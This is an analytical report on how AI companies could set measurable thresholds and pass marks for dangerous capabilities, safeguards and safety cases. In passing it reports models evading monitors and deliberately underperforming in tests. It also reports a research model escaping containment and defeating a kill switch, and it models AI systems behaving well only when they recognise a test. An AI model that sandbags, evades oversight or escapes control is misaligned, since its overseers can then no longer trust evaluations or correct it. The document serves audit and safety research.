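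With about 77 people per group, a trial has about a one in five chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 10%. It can reliably detect only a rise to about 20% or more.

Rarer successes require far larger groups. If a biology student's chance of making a weapon rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 500, the same formula gives about 23,500 people per group. Researchers therefore have to use easier tasks, so that enough people succeed, and then judge what the results imply about the real danger.

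Trials are also slow. Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026, six months after the last session, and by then Anthropic had released two newer versions of Claude Opus.

Computer-based studies are easier to run. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), 10 people without a scientific background answered written questions, and another 47, who had scientific backgrounds and could program, did longer tasks on a computer. Such studies can measure help with knowledge and analysis but not with hands-on work. This limitation matters because models do well on written tests. According to Anterola and colleagues, Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, scored about 35% on a test of practical virology knowledge, while experts scored about 22%.

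Anthropic runs its own trials, in which it scores laboratory plans that people write with and without a model. Before testing, it set its warning level at a doubling of the score. Claude Opus 4 multiplied scores by 1.82 and Claude Opus 4.5 by 1.97, just below the warning level. Anthropic then judged Claude Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. As Anterola and colleagues point out, the samples were small and Anthropic gave no confidence intervals, so all these differences could be noise. A slightly different group of participants could easily have put Opus 4.5 over the warning level. A doubled score also doesn't mean that a plan is twice as likely to work.

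### Why biology has no numerical threshold yet

Anterola and colleagues tried to estimate expected harm from biological attacks as they had for cybercrime, but stopped before producing a number. For cybercrime, they could compare the number of attacks, the success rate and the damage with records. Sophisticated biological attacks are so rare in modern times that all three inputs have to come from expert judgement, which nobody can check against actual attacks.

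The available tests also measure the wrong parts of the problem. Anterola and colleagues divide an attack into six stages, from planning to avoiding detection. Models already help a lot with the stages that depend on information. But if a stage already succeeds half the time, even perfect help can only double the overall chance of success. If a stage that depends on practical skill succeeds 1% of the time, help could raise the overall chance up to a hundredfold, but researchers have few tests of how much AI helps with such stages. Anterola and colleagues found no biological test that covers the whole process, leaves room above the best models' scores and is accepted by other researchers.

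They did outline the rule they would use if experts supplied the missing estimates. A computer would simulate many possible values for each stage. The developer would have to strengthen its safeguards if, for example, at least a tenth of the simulations showed the model doubling the chance of a successful attack, provided the help came at the practical stages. Greater uncertainty would make this requirement more likely to apply, because a wider range of estimates is more likely to include a doubling.

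Some companies classify models as dangerous as a precaution. In May 2025, Anthropic provisionally treated Claude Opus 4 as having crossed its lower threshold, and has kept that classification for later models. OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High even though it did "not have definitive evidence" that the model met the definition. Google DeepMind, by contrast, concluded in November 2025 that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached its threshold.

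A company that classifies a model this way applies the safeguards without first having to prove uplift. Outsiders can then focus on testing whether the safeguards work, which is usually faster than training hundreds of novices. But legitimate biologists may face restrictions on a model that adds little danger, and the company would need a large trial to justify lifting them.

Precaution is also harder to apply at the upper thresholds, because adequate safeguards may not exist and the developer may have to withhold the model. Anthropic reported that ruling out its upper threshold had become "less clear" for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, so better measurements are still needed.

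### How much faster is too fast

AI that speeds up AI research would leave less time to prepare for every other danger, and might produce models that people understand less well. The three companies describe the speed-up they are worried about in different ways:

| Company | Speed-up | Compared with | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Twice as fast | The fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much | Two years' normal progress in one year |
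| OpenAI, Critical | Five times as fast | Progress in 2024 | "Several months" |
| Google DeepMind | "Substantially" faster | Historical rates | Not stated |

The row for Anthropic includes the baseline from its July 2026 policy, as described in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). Anthropic also requires that AI plausibly caused much of the speed-up. OpenAI's example is a model that produces, in four weeks, an improvement as large as the one between the o1 and o3 models.

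Anterola and colleagues calculate that the two numerical thresholds allow the same amount of extra progress if "several months" means three:

Anthropic: (2 − 1) × 12 months = 12 months of extra progress

OpenAI: (5 − 1) × 3 months = 12 months of extra progress

They therefore propose OpenAI's factor of five, sustained for at least three months, as a minimum standard for all three companies. But the thresholds are not interchangeable, even though they represent equal extra progress. A company that progressed at double its previous pace for three years would meet Anthropic's threshold after one year but would never meet OpenAI's.

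### Looking for a break in the trend

To check for such a speed-up, Anterola and colleagues propose three steps:

1. Measure progress with an index that combines many tests, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).
2. Calculate how fast the company's scores rose during a fixed period in the past.
3. Divide the recent rate by the past rate. The company has crossed the threshold if the result is at least five over three months or more.

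They tried this on Claude Mythos Preview, which scored 161 on Anthropic's version of the index in April 2026. Opus 4.5 had scored 145, 134 days earlier. That 16-point gain is equivalent to 43.6 points a year, compared with 16.4 points a year between the earlier models Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The newer rate is about 2.7 times the older one, well below five.

The result depends heavily on a few scores, which Anterola and colleagues read from a graph. If the score for Opus 4.5 was two points too low and the score for Mythos Preview two points too high, the ratio falls to 2.0. Fitting a line through more models would make the result less sensitive to such errors.

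The result also depends on which past period the company uses as its baseline. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up around the time reasoning models appeared in 2024. A company that includes the faster period in its baseline will find a smaller speed-up afterwards. If it keeps moving the baseline forward, it might never find a speed-up, even if progress became many times faster over several years.

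This test can detect a speed-up only after it has happened. If a company's progress suddenly became five times as fast, it would make 15 months of normal progress in the three months before the test could confirm the change. The delay could be longer if the company used its best model internally before publishing a score. The company builds each model with the help of earlier ones, so a model's score cannot show how much that model will speed up work on its successor.

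### Measuring a speed-up from inside a company

METR had much better access than the public when it examined Anthropic's pace of research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data. They estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the speed-up.

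Since the interval includes 2, this measurement alone cannot show whether Anthropic had doubled its pace. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, concluded from the assessment that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. METR's baseline runs until October 2025, so if AI was already speeding up research by then, the speed-up compared with a period before AI contributed much would be larger.

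METR's separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but called it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to Cotra, Anthropic wrote only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold when it filed for a stock-market listing in early November. In the 10 November filing that Zinner quotes, Anthropic determined that it had met the threshold, so the determination may have come several months late.

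METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. The company wanted to remove confidential information that might help competitors speed up their own work. That is a legitimate concern for safety as well as business, but the redactions mean that outsiders cannot repeat METR's work and have to trust its judgement.

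Asking employees how much AI helps them is a poor substitute. METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's February risk report partly because its staff survey had a small sample and unsuitable questions. Employees' productivity also differs from overall progress, which depends on computing power as well as researchers' work. Cotra therefore estimates that AI would have to make researchers roughly ten times as fast to double the pace of progress. She considers the figure very uncertain, but it suggests that a company whose staff work twice as fast may still be far from Anthropic's threshold.

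### When the measurements disagree

A tester could also measure how well models do the tasks that make up AI research. METR tracks the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model can complete half the time. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that this length doubled every four months on METR's original tasks. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) gives a doubling time of slightly more than six months for 2019 to 2025. If the difference reflects a change over time, progress is now at least 1.5 times as fast.

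The measurements became less precise as models improved. METR's older set had few tasks long enough to challenge the best models, so its estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had a wide confidence interval, from 5.3 to 66 hours. For *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR added longer tasks and others that are harder to score. In one task, models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America.

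Performance at real work may lag even further behind. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares task lengths extrapolated from tests with data OpenAI and Google published about work inside their companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated length was 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's.

Human experts can provide a direct comparison for some research skills. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested how well models choose experiments and interpret the results. They recruited 24 experts for eight open-ended problems and used the best human attempt at each as the baseline. The experts and the models only described the experiments they wanted, and the same coding agent ran them all, so differences in programming skill could not affect the result. Claude Opus 5.5 used computing time 2.3 times as efficiently as the experts, with a confidence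 interval from 1.15 to 4.37.

Jaffe and Sherburn found a speed-up in one measure but not in another. Models' efficiency doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every three months afterwards. The quality of the models' final results doubled about every 14.6 months throughout. A company free to choose between these measures after seeing the data could report either a sharp acceleration or none.

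Even the faster trend may not apply to all research. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four of the problems, the two models they tested became about half as efficient, though the sample was too small to confirm the drop. They also classified 540 of the models' solutions by originality and found none that introduced a wholly new component.

### Two criteria with all six parts

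The table below gives an acceptance criterion for each kind of threshold. The numbers are illustrative, and "judgement" marks choices that the evidence does not settle.

| Part | Help with biological weapons | Faster AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Increase in the share of novices who complete a harmless stand-in project when they can use the model (choice of project: judgement) | The company's current rate of progress on a fixed index, divided by its past rate (choice of index: judgement) |
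| Limit | 5 percentage points (judgement) | 2 (judgement) |
| Conditions | Science students without laboratory experience; eight weeks (judgement); model without safety filters; control group with internet access but no AI models | Past rate from 2024 (judgement); each model dated from its first internal use; same computing budget for every model (size: judgement) |
| Procedure and sample | Random assignment; 430 people per group, based on an expected 5% success rate without the model (judgement); markers who do not know the groups | An outside evaluator tests all the company's leading models from the past year, every three months (judgement) |
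| Confidence | 95% confidence that the increase is below the limit (judgement) | 95% confidence that the ratio is below the limit (judgement) |
| Decision and decider | Unless the model passes, the chief executive must keep the full biological safeguards in place (judgement) | Unless the company passes, the chief executive must obtain an outside risk review before anyone uses a more capable model internally (judgement) |

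If the success rate without the model is 5%, a model that gives no help would pass the biological criterion about 19 times in 20, and one that raises the rate to 10% would pass about once in 20. If 22 of the 430 people in the control group succeeded, the model would pass with up to 31 successes in the group that used it.

The developer would also have to specify the statistical formula in advance. For the trial by Hong and colleagues, a simple formula puts the highest plausible increase at 4.9 percentage points, just within the limit, but a formula better suited to small numbers gives 5.4, which exceeds it. That trial would also be too small to meet the sample size requirement.

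The criterion for AI research leaves out the cause of the speed-up, which is the hardest part of Anthropic's threshold to check. Anterola and colleagues argue that faster progress could justify stronger precautions whatever its cause. METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 would trigger the outside review, although it comes from a different baseline. If future measurements were no more precise, a company would need a review whenever its estimated speed-up exceeded about 1.4. A company that considers this too strict could publish better data to narrow the interval.

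## Setting pass marks for safeguards

When a company treats a model as dangerous without waiting for proof, public safety depends on whether the safeguards work. OpenAI promises not to release such a model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. An auditor can turn a risk limit into a numerical pass mark for safeguards against misuse. But testing a safeguard by counting how often it fails makes it look stronger than it is, because attackers can try again and share what works.

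### What would count as a failure

In its framework, OpenAI promises to identify, for each safeguard, a way of measuring how well it works and a pass mark, called an "efficacy threshold". The results go to an internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, which can recommend release, ask for more tests or find the safeguards inadequate. The chief executive or their appointee makes the final decision. The framework gives no values for the thresholds, so outsiders don't know what result would stop a release.

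OpenAI once used a simpler method, repeating its capability tests on the model with the safeguards in place. It dropped this method in 2025 as "flawed". The decision was reasonable, since a test that ends at the first refusal shows little about whether the safeguards would stop someone who keeps trying.

It is just as hard to show that a company has broken other commitments. The EU code of practice requires companies to keep risks "acceptable". The Future of Life Institute compared the 2025 frameworks and found that Anthropic described its required protections against misuse as broad outcomes, without "actionable and measurable protocols", and that xAI's safeguards did not correspond to its thresholds. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* acknowledges that the company "cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers".

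Companies often compare a safeguard with an earlier one instead. OpenAI described Astra as "significantly more robust" than GPT-5.6 Sol to jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to give help it was trained to refuse. In OpenAI's cyber test, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to refuse about five times as many attempts as Astra did, but Astra is also more capable. If each successful jailbreak now lets an attacker do more than five times as much harm, the risk has gone up.

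OpenAI may also relax the standard for its safeguards if another developer releases an equally dangerous model with weaker ones. It would have to judge that this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and stay more protective than the other developer.

### Misuse, theft and the model's own actions

Safeguards have to stop people from misusing a model, stop thieves from taking it, and stop the model from doing harm on its own initiative. Auditors have very different tools for each.

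| Danger | What an auditor can measure | Existing standards | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | How much work it takes to get dangerous help; how many false identities pass the checks | US government standard for identity checks (NIST SP 800-63A) | An agreed pass mark for filters and monitoring |
| Theft of the model | Whether the required controls are in place; whether hired attackers can get in | General security standards such as ISO 27001 and NIST SP 800-53; RAND's security levels | A reliable estimate of the chance of theft |
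| The model's own harmful actions | The share of staged harmful actions that monitors catch; whether the model can leave its test environment | None comparable | A pass mark, and a way to test a model that may hide its behaviour |

Security against theft has the most developed standards. OpenAI requires strong multi-factor authentication for access to its High models and requires several people to approve changes to critical systems. An auditor can check both from the company's records. However, compliance does not establish how often the protection will fail, and the same is true of aviation's rules for writing software.

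Pass marks are hardest to set for safeguards against the model's own actions. OpenAI suggests having testers pose as a hostile AI agent, or train one, and checking that monitors detect its harmful behaviour with a "high recall rate", meaning they miss little of it, but it doesn't specify a rate. When testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in tests without being detected, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks.

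OpenAI's main reassurance was that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to break security rules. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. This is encouraging, but Astra is also better at controlling the written reasoning that monitors read, so some of the drop could come from misbehaviour the monitors missed.

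Claims about containment are easier to refute, because one escape is enough. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that an OpenAI research model escaped a restricted training environment on 20 September and that the company's kill switch failed. In November, OpenAI said its research systems stop a model's output within 35 seconds of the instruction, according to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026) from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞. An auditor could check that figure with a stopwatch.

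### From a risk limit to a pass mark

For cyber misuse, Anterola and colleagues calculate how well the safeguards would have to work. To keep the harm added by a model like Claude Mythos Preview to $1 billion a year, the safeguards can let through at most this share of the $67.9 billion estimated for public access:

$1 billion ÷ $67.9 billion = 1.5%

For a benchmark of $500 million, the share is 0.74%. These pass marks require cutting risk by factors of about 68 and 136. Anterola and colleagues guess that safety filters on a public model would let through 58% of the harm, a reduction factor of less than 2, while restricting the model to vetted customers would let through about 0.5%. The pass marks are therefore targets for an audit and don't show that any company meets them.

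The pass mark is only as certain as the harm estimate it is based on. The safeguards could let through 7.4% and still meet the $1 billion benchmark using the lowest plausible figure for worldwide cybercrime, but only 0.74% using the highest.

A factor of 68 falls in the SIL 1 band and a factor of 136 in SIL 2, but the similarity is only numerical. An attacker can look for the one request in 68 that gets through and keep using it, and the factor of 68 is an average over very different criminals. Without these differences, a company could demonstrate a factor of 68 with about 200 trials without a failure, and a factor of 136 with about 400.

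That average can hide a failure to stop the most dangerous attackers. The most sophisticated attacks contribute only $0.25 billion to the estimate, even with public access. A company could therefore stop none of them and still meet the $1 billion benchmark, provided it kept out about 99% of other attackers. A separate pass mark for each group of attackers would prevent this.

Anterola and colleagues also break exposure down into parts that an auditor could measure separately:

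exposure = access × ability × volume × missed detection + leakage

Suppose identity checks admit 10% of the criminals who want access. Filters leave those people with half of the model's useful ability, usage limits hold them to 60% of the volume they would like, and monitors miss 40% of what they do. Leakage, such as use of a stolen copy, adds 0.2%:

0.10 × 0.50 × 0.60 × 0.40 + 0.002 = 1.4%

The safeguards just meet the 1.5% mark. If monitors actually miss 50% of misuse, exposure is 1.7% and the safeguards fail. In a test with only 50 staged cases, such monitors would miss 20 or fewer about one time in ten, and so appear to pass.

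Because downloadable weights double the estimated harm, a 1% chance that thieves steal a model and publish it at the start of the year would add an expected 2% to exposure. That alone would make the company miss the pass mark, even if its filters were perfect.

### Layers that fail together

Companies usually rely on several layers of protection. If a filter and a monitoring system each miss 10% of dangerous requests, and their failures are independent, both will miss 1% of those requests, which would meet the 1.5% mark.

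Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one cause defeats several layers at once. If a tenth of each layer's failures have a cause that defeats both, the chance that a request gets through is:

0.01 + 0.09 × 0.09 = 1.8%

The 0.01 is the chance of a shared failure, and 0.09 is the chance that any one layer fails for a reason of its own. The safeguards now miss the pass mark, although each layer performs as well as before. A third layer with the same weakness would reduce the figure to about 1.1%. Adding more layers would never meet the stricter 0.74% mark, because the shared failures alone are 1%.

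In October 2024, Anthropic described plans for four layers of safeguards, some of which depend on others: access controls, classifiers that screen requests and answers in real time, slower monitoring that examines answers in more depth, and a rapid response to any jailbreak it discovers. The rapid response depends on detecting the jailbreak first, and monitoring is one way to do that, so if the monitoring misses an attack, the response may never start. Anthropic also planned to update the classifiers with data from the monitoring. This fixes known gaps faster, but if both systems learn from the same examples, they may overlook the same kinds of request.

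Testing each layer separately would not reveal the problem. A tester has to send the same attempts through all the layers and count how many get past every one. In 1,000 attempts, the two-layer system above would let through about 18 instead of the expected 10.

### Attackers who try again

A filter that misses 1% of attempts sounds strong. But if an attacker makes 100 independent attempts, the chance that at least one gets through is:

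1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 63%

To hold an attacker's chance of getting through at least once in 100 attempts to 1.5%, the filter could miss only about 1 attempt in 6,600. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 20,000 test attempts without a miss. Even at that miss rate, an attacker who tried 1,000 times would have about a 14% chance of getting through at least once.

Real attempts are not independent, so the true figure could be lower than 63% if the attacker repeats the same request and mostly gets the same refusal, or higher if the attacker learns from each refusal. If a company also closes an account after three suspicious requests, each account gives the attacker only about a 3% chance, and 100 attempts require 34 accounts. The attacker's success then depends as much on how easily a banned user can open new accounts as on the filter's failure rate.

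Different measures of the same safeguard can give very different results, as a public contest showed in February 2025. Anthropic challenged people to get past its Constitutional Classifiers on eight levels of forbidden questions. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports that 339 participants had more than 300,000 chats with the model, and four teams passed all eight levels. That is about one complete success for every 75,000 chats, or one for every 85 participants. One of the teams used a single jailbreak that worked on every level. If the team had published it, anyone could have used it until Anthropic fixed the problem, and the failure rates from the contest would no longer have applied.

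### Measuring effort instead

A better measure is how much work it takes to defeat a safeguard. OpenAI's framework lists this as a possible test, called "success per resources". The tester gives skilled people a fixed amount of time, money and computing power, and records how much they use before they get a complete dangerous answer.

An auditor can connect the effort needed to defeat a safeguard to a risk limit by estimating how persistent attackers are. Imagine 1,000 people who want a model's help with a serious crime. If their attempts keep failing, 900 give up within a day, another 90 within a month, and 10 keep trying for longer. A safeguard that takes two days to defeat leaves 100 still trying, or 10%. One that takes more than a month leaves 10, or 1%, which meets the 1.5% limit. The company's pass mark would then be a month of skilled work.

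This method is limited because nobody knows how many attackers are that persistent. Even so, effort is more informative than a failure rate, because it includes repeated attempts and what attackers learn between them. A company also gets credit for safeguards that slow attackers down without stopping them, such as identity checks and account bans.

However, effort measures only the first success. Once an attacker shares a method, the next person needs almost no effort, so a company also needs a pass mark for how quickly it blocks a shared method. Suppose a safeguard fails completely while a shared jailbreak is circulating and works perfectly the rest of the time. If misuse is spread evenly over the year, a limit of 1.5% allows about five and a half days of failure. With ten shared jailbreaks a year, the company would have about 13 hours to fix each one. In practice it would have less, because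 attackers would rush to use a jailbreak while it worked.

### What an auditor would need to see

Most of the evidence is inside the company. The table adapts the lists in OpenAI's framework and in Anterola and colleagues' study.

| Evidence | What to measure | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Identity checks | Share of test applicants with false identities or front companies who get access | The applicants are amateurs, but the danger comes from professionals |
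| Red-team results | Skilled time and money needed for a complete dangerous answer | Testers attacked an older version, or had to stop early |
| Monitoring | Share of staged misuse that monitors miss | The staged cases are easier to spot than real ones |
| Account theft | Share of trusted accounts that outsiders steal, borrow or buy | The company counts only the cases it has noticed |
| Response times | Time from the first successful attack to the alert, the block and the repair | The clock starts at the alert, which leaves out the time nobody noticed |
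| Protection of the weights | Whether hired attackers can reach them | The company offers a security certificate instead of a test |

Red-team results, which come from people a company asks to attack its own safeguards, need careful reading because companies change their safeguards often. Anthropic's 2025 report on how well its safeguards worked covers large-scale human tests of earlier versions of the classifiers and separate tests of the pre-release versions. An auditor would have to decide how far the earlier results still applied.

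Response times need a precise start and end. OpenAI's target is an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity, which is long enough for an AI agent to do a great deal, and the target sets no deadline for acting on the alert.

### Anthropic's red-teaming goal

Few safeguard goals have both a stated pass condition and a published result. One that does appears in Anthropic's February 2026 roadmap. By 1 January 2027, Anthropic wanted a method of finding jailbreaks that "outperforms the collective contributions" of the hundreds of participants in its bug bounty, a public reward programme.

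Anthropic declared the goal met on 19 October 2026. It had built an automated system and compared it with the results of bounties on its biological weapons classifiers between April and September. The comparison covered 24 pairs, from eight questions and three generations of classifiers. The system beat the best human submission on 23 pairs and matched it on the other. The system took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had run for weeks or months.

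This result is very unlikely to be luck. The pairs are not independent, since they reuse the same eight questions. But even if each question counts only once, a system that was only as good as the humans would come out ahead on all eight one time in 256.

It is less clear whether the result matches the goal. Anthropic compared its system with the best human submission for each pair, but the goal concerned everyone's contributions together. Suppose the bounty participants found 40 different weaknesses and the system found one serious weakness per pair. The system could win every comparison and still miss most of what the humans found. Anthropic itself judged that its findings met its stated test of being "more substantial in aggregate". It has an interest in the answer because, as GovAI noted, it has said that falling short of its roadmap goals would "reflect poorly" on it. Anthropic plans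 to publish more details. An outside judge could compare the two sets of findings without knowing which came from the system, and would want to know whether the system had learned from the submissions it beat.

The goal also set a pass mark for the attackers rather than the classifiers. Anthropic now has a stronger way to test its safeguards, but the announcement sets no limit on how much the system may find before a classifier counts as failing. The result shows how quickly a pass mark based on effort can go out of date. If criminals could build a similar system, a safeguard that takes people a month to defeat might last two days.

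## Judging a safety argument where no single number will do

A company can set a pass mark for one filter or one test, but deciding whether to release a model also depends on questions no single test can settle, such as whether the testers tried hard enough. Safety engineers bring the evidence together in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. An outsider can reject a bad safety case if the company has stated beforehand what would make it fail. Anthropic's policy calls for such arguments, and OpenAI hopes to produce them for its training runs, but both companies have left themselves a lot of room to decide afterwards what counts as a good one.

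### How a safety case works

Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to Feakins and colleagues. Other industries adopted them after serious accidents, because fixed design rules had not pushed companies to examine the safety of a whole system. The reviewer assumes that the system is unsafe until the company's argument shows otherwise.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes four parts of a safety case. The scope specifies the system, who can use it and with what safeguards. The objective defines "safe enough". The argument breaks the top claim into smaller claims that would together make it true, and the evidence supports each of them. Test results alone are not a safety case, because somebody still has to explain why they are enough. Feakins and colleagues found this explanation missing from a published safety case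 template for AI, which put evidence directly under the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack.

Reviewers then look for defeaters, which are facts that would make a claim false or its evidence inadequate. If a developer concludes that a model cannot hack a network because its attempts failed, one defeater would be that the testers stopped each attempt too early.

### A short case that a model lacks an ability

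Suppose a developer wants to show that a new model takes over a small company's network in fewer than 5% of attempts when nobody helps it. The case covers six months of public access through the developer's own service, with up to 100 million tokens per attempt. It needs five smaller claims:

| Claim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The test network is no harder to take over than a real one | Professional hackers compare it with real networks | The model takes over a real network of similar size |
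| The model succeeds in fewer than 5% of attempts on it | No success in 59 attempts | One success |
| The testers brought out the model's full ability | A version that doesn't refuse, good tools, and scores that stop rising with more tokens | Another team gets much further with different tools |
| The model did not hold back | Extra training on similar tasks brings no sudden jump in scores | Signs that the model recognised the test and underperformed |
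| Its ability will not grow too much in six months | A forecast of improvements in tools and prompts | Faster improvement than the forecast allowed |

The second claim is the easiest to check. The first is weaker than it looks, even if the test network has no active defenders and so seems easy to attack. A real company may have left open a well-known flaw that the test network lacks, and the model could get in through that flaw even after failing all 59 test attempts.

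The fifth claim can fail without any change to the model, because users may write better software to run it. In their sketch of a safety case, Buhl and colleagues therefore include a buffer for a year of expected improvements in prompts and supporting software, and for some further training. The developer must write a new case once progress has used up the buffer. A reviewer could check whether this has happened by repeating the test every few months with the best public tools.

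Small doubts about each claim add up. If a reviewer is 90% sure of each of the five, and the doubts are independent, the chance that all five are true is:

0.9⁵ = 59%

To be 95% sure of the whole argument, the reviewer would have to be about 99% sure of each claim.

Even then, the developer would have shown that the success rate is below 5%, but not that 5% is safe. Buhl and colleagues think a safety case must also justify the threshold. For cyberattacks, the central harm estimate led to a stricter limit of 2.5%, which holds only if defensive AI cancels the added low-skill crime.

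Buhl and colleagues' sketch has a much more demanding objective. The yearly chance that the model causes an event with at least 1,000 deaths must be below 1 in 10 million. They offer the figure only as an illustration, but it exposes a limit on what any argument can establish. Suppose a reviewer sees a 1% chance that the argument is wrong, and thinks that the yearly chance of disaster would then be 1 in 10,000. The reviewer's estimate of the risk is at least:

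1/100 × 1/10,000 = 1/1,000,000

That is ten times the limit, even if the model is perfectly safe whenever the argument is right.

### Why a model's aims resist a pass mark

Once a model can cause a disaster, the developer has to argue that safeguards will prevent it or that the model will not try. For AI systems with wide access to sensitive assets, Anthropic recommends a "strong argument" that no sabotage by these systems will permanently make a global catastrophe much more likely. Nobody can observe a change in that likelihood, so a tester would need an indicator, and good ones are hard to find.

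Engineers use the records of thousands of valves to estimate how often one fails. No AI system has caused a global catastrophe, and smaller incidents, such as the break-in by OpenAI's agents during a hacking test, are too few and too varied to estimate a failure rate from. It is also unclear what to count. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a model that has learned a slightly wrong goal is a hazard from the start, or only once it could do billions of dollars of damage, and who should decide.

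The danger also changes with each model. A new valve of the same design will fail in much the same way as the old one, but a more capable model may find ways around a monitor that caught its predecessor. Anthropic expects the safety argument to change too, so a pass mark written for an early argument would be of little use for a later one. At first, a developer may be able to rely mainly on what the model cannot do. Later, it will probably need some combination of restricted access, monitoring, proof that the model cannot sabotage anything unnoticed, and evidence that the model has no tendency to deceive.

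The deepest problem is that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Suppose testers give a model 3,000 opportunities for sabotage and it takes none. If it behaves the same way in real use, they can be 95% confident that it would take fewer than 1 in 1,000. But suppose it recognises 90% of the tests and behaves perfectly in those, while in all other situations it takes 1 opportunity in 1,000. Only 300 tests are then informative, and the chance of seeing no sabotage is:

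0.999³⁰⁰ = 74%

The testers would need about 30,000 tests to make up for this, and they could calculate that number only if they knew how often the model recognised a test.

Anthropic's policy warns that AI may increasingly be able to "detect and manipulate testing". It also says AI systems may eventually do much of the research behind a risk assessment, so a developer would have to consider whether those systems had tampered with the evidence.

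Some researchers hope to get a number from the training method instead. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) considers training in which AI systems argue against each other in front of a judge. Its core claim is that this training can put an upper limit on the share of a model's outputs that are misaligned, as long as the model does not deliberately underperform during training. But whether the model does so depends on its aims, which are what the developer set out to establish.

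Developers can still set pass marks for parts of the argument, such as the share of staged sabotage attempts that monitors catch or the share of tests that a model appears to recognise. Meeting them would not prove that the model is safe, but a bad result would be a good reason to reject the argument.

### What would let a reviewer say no

Anthropic used to ask for a "compelling case", and its March 2025 policy promised one that the company was not overlooking any way a model could pose a substantial risk. *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, by Collman, Rogero and Brewer, pointed to an apparent exception in the same document. Anthropic had left highly persuasive AI out of its commitments because it did not yet understand the danger well enough. That reasonably explains the gap but is not evidence that the gap is harmless.

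The standard in the current policy is a "strong argument" instead. The change of adjective matters little, since neither word comes with a test. Britain's Ministry of Defence also uses the word "compelling" in its definition of a safety case. To be usable, such a standard needs a procedure under which an argument can fail.

A safety argument would be easier to judge if its claims were fixed in advance, its defeaters listed, a reviewer named, any dissent recorded and a review date set. It could then have an acceptance criterion much like any other. The quantity is the number of defeaters the developer has not answered, and the limit is zero. The reviewer must be able to add defeaters to the list, because otherwise a developer could pass by thinking of very few.

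In September 2026 OpenAI published guidelines for safety cases in reinforcement learning, which trains a model through rewards. The company wrote that structured safety documentation "should be required" before any such run of a frontier model continues. It called full safety cases "an aspirational north star" because new abilities appear at each stage, making it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. The table compares these guidelines with Anthropic's policy. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a summary by 卜 on a Chinese news site, is the source for the details about OpenAI.

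| What a reviewer needs | Anthropic's policy, July 2026 | OpenAI's guidelines, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claims fixed in advance | Partly: the policy words the claims but sets no measure of success | Partly: the case must cover alignment training, containment and monitoring |
| Listed defeaters | No | Partly: an unanswered priority alert pauses the run, and new flaws that may undermine the case call for a pause plan |
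| Named reviewer | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The head of research or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, each with a veto |
| Recorded dissent | Partly: staff criticism goes to the decision-makers and the board | Yes: a member of another team writes a dissent report, and the training team must respond |
| Date for review | A new Risk Report every three to six months | Before a run starts or continues |

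OpenAI's veto is a strong feature because it lets the most sceptical senior reviewer decide. But the reviewers all work for the company that wants the model, and the guidelines cover training rather than release. 卜 reports that OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice and expected to revise them.

A recent case at OpenAI shows why written dissent is useful. The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026) reports that two employees emailed top executives about security months before the company's models escaped their tests and attacked other organisations. Executives replied that testing had to move as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. Under the new guidelines, the training team would have to answer a dissent report, and auditors could later compare the answer with what happened.

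The procedure works only if people are willing to write honest dissents. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety employees, one of whom had co-led its safety case programme. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny wrongdoing and write that the dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to speak. This is one side of a dispute, but a reviewer who receives a dissent report with no serious objections would want to know whether its author felt free to raise any.

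### Cases written to confirm a conclusion

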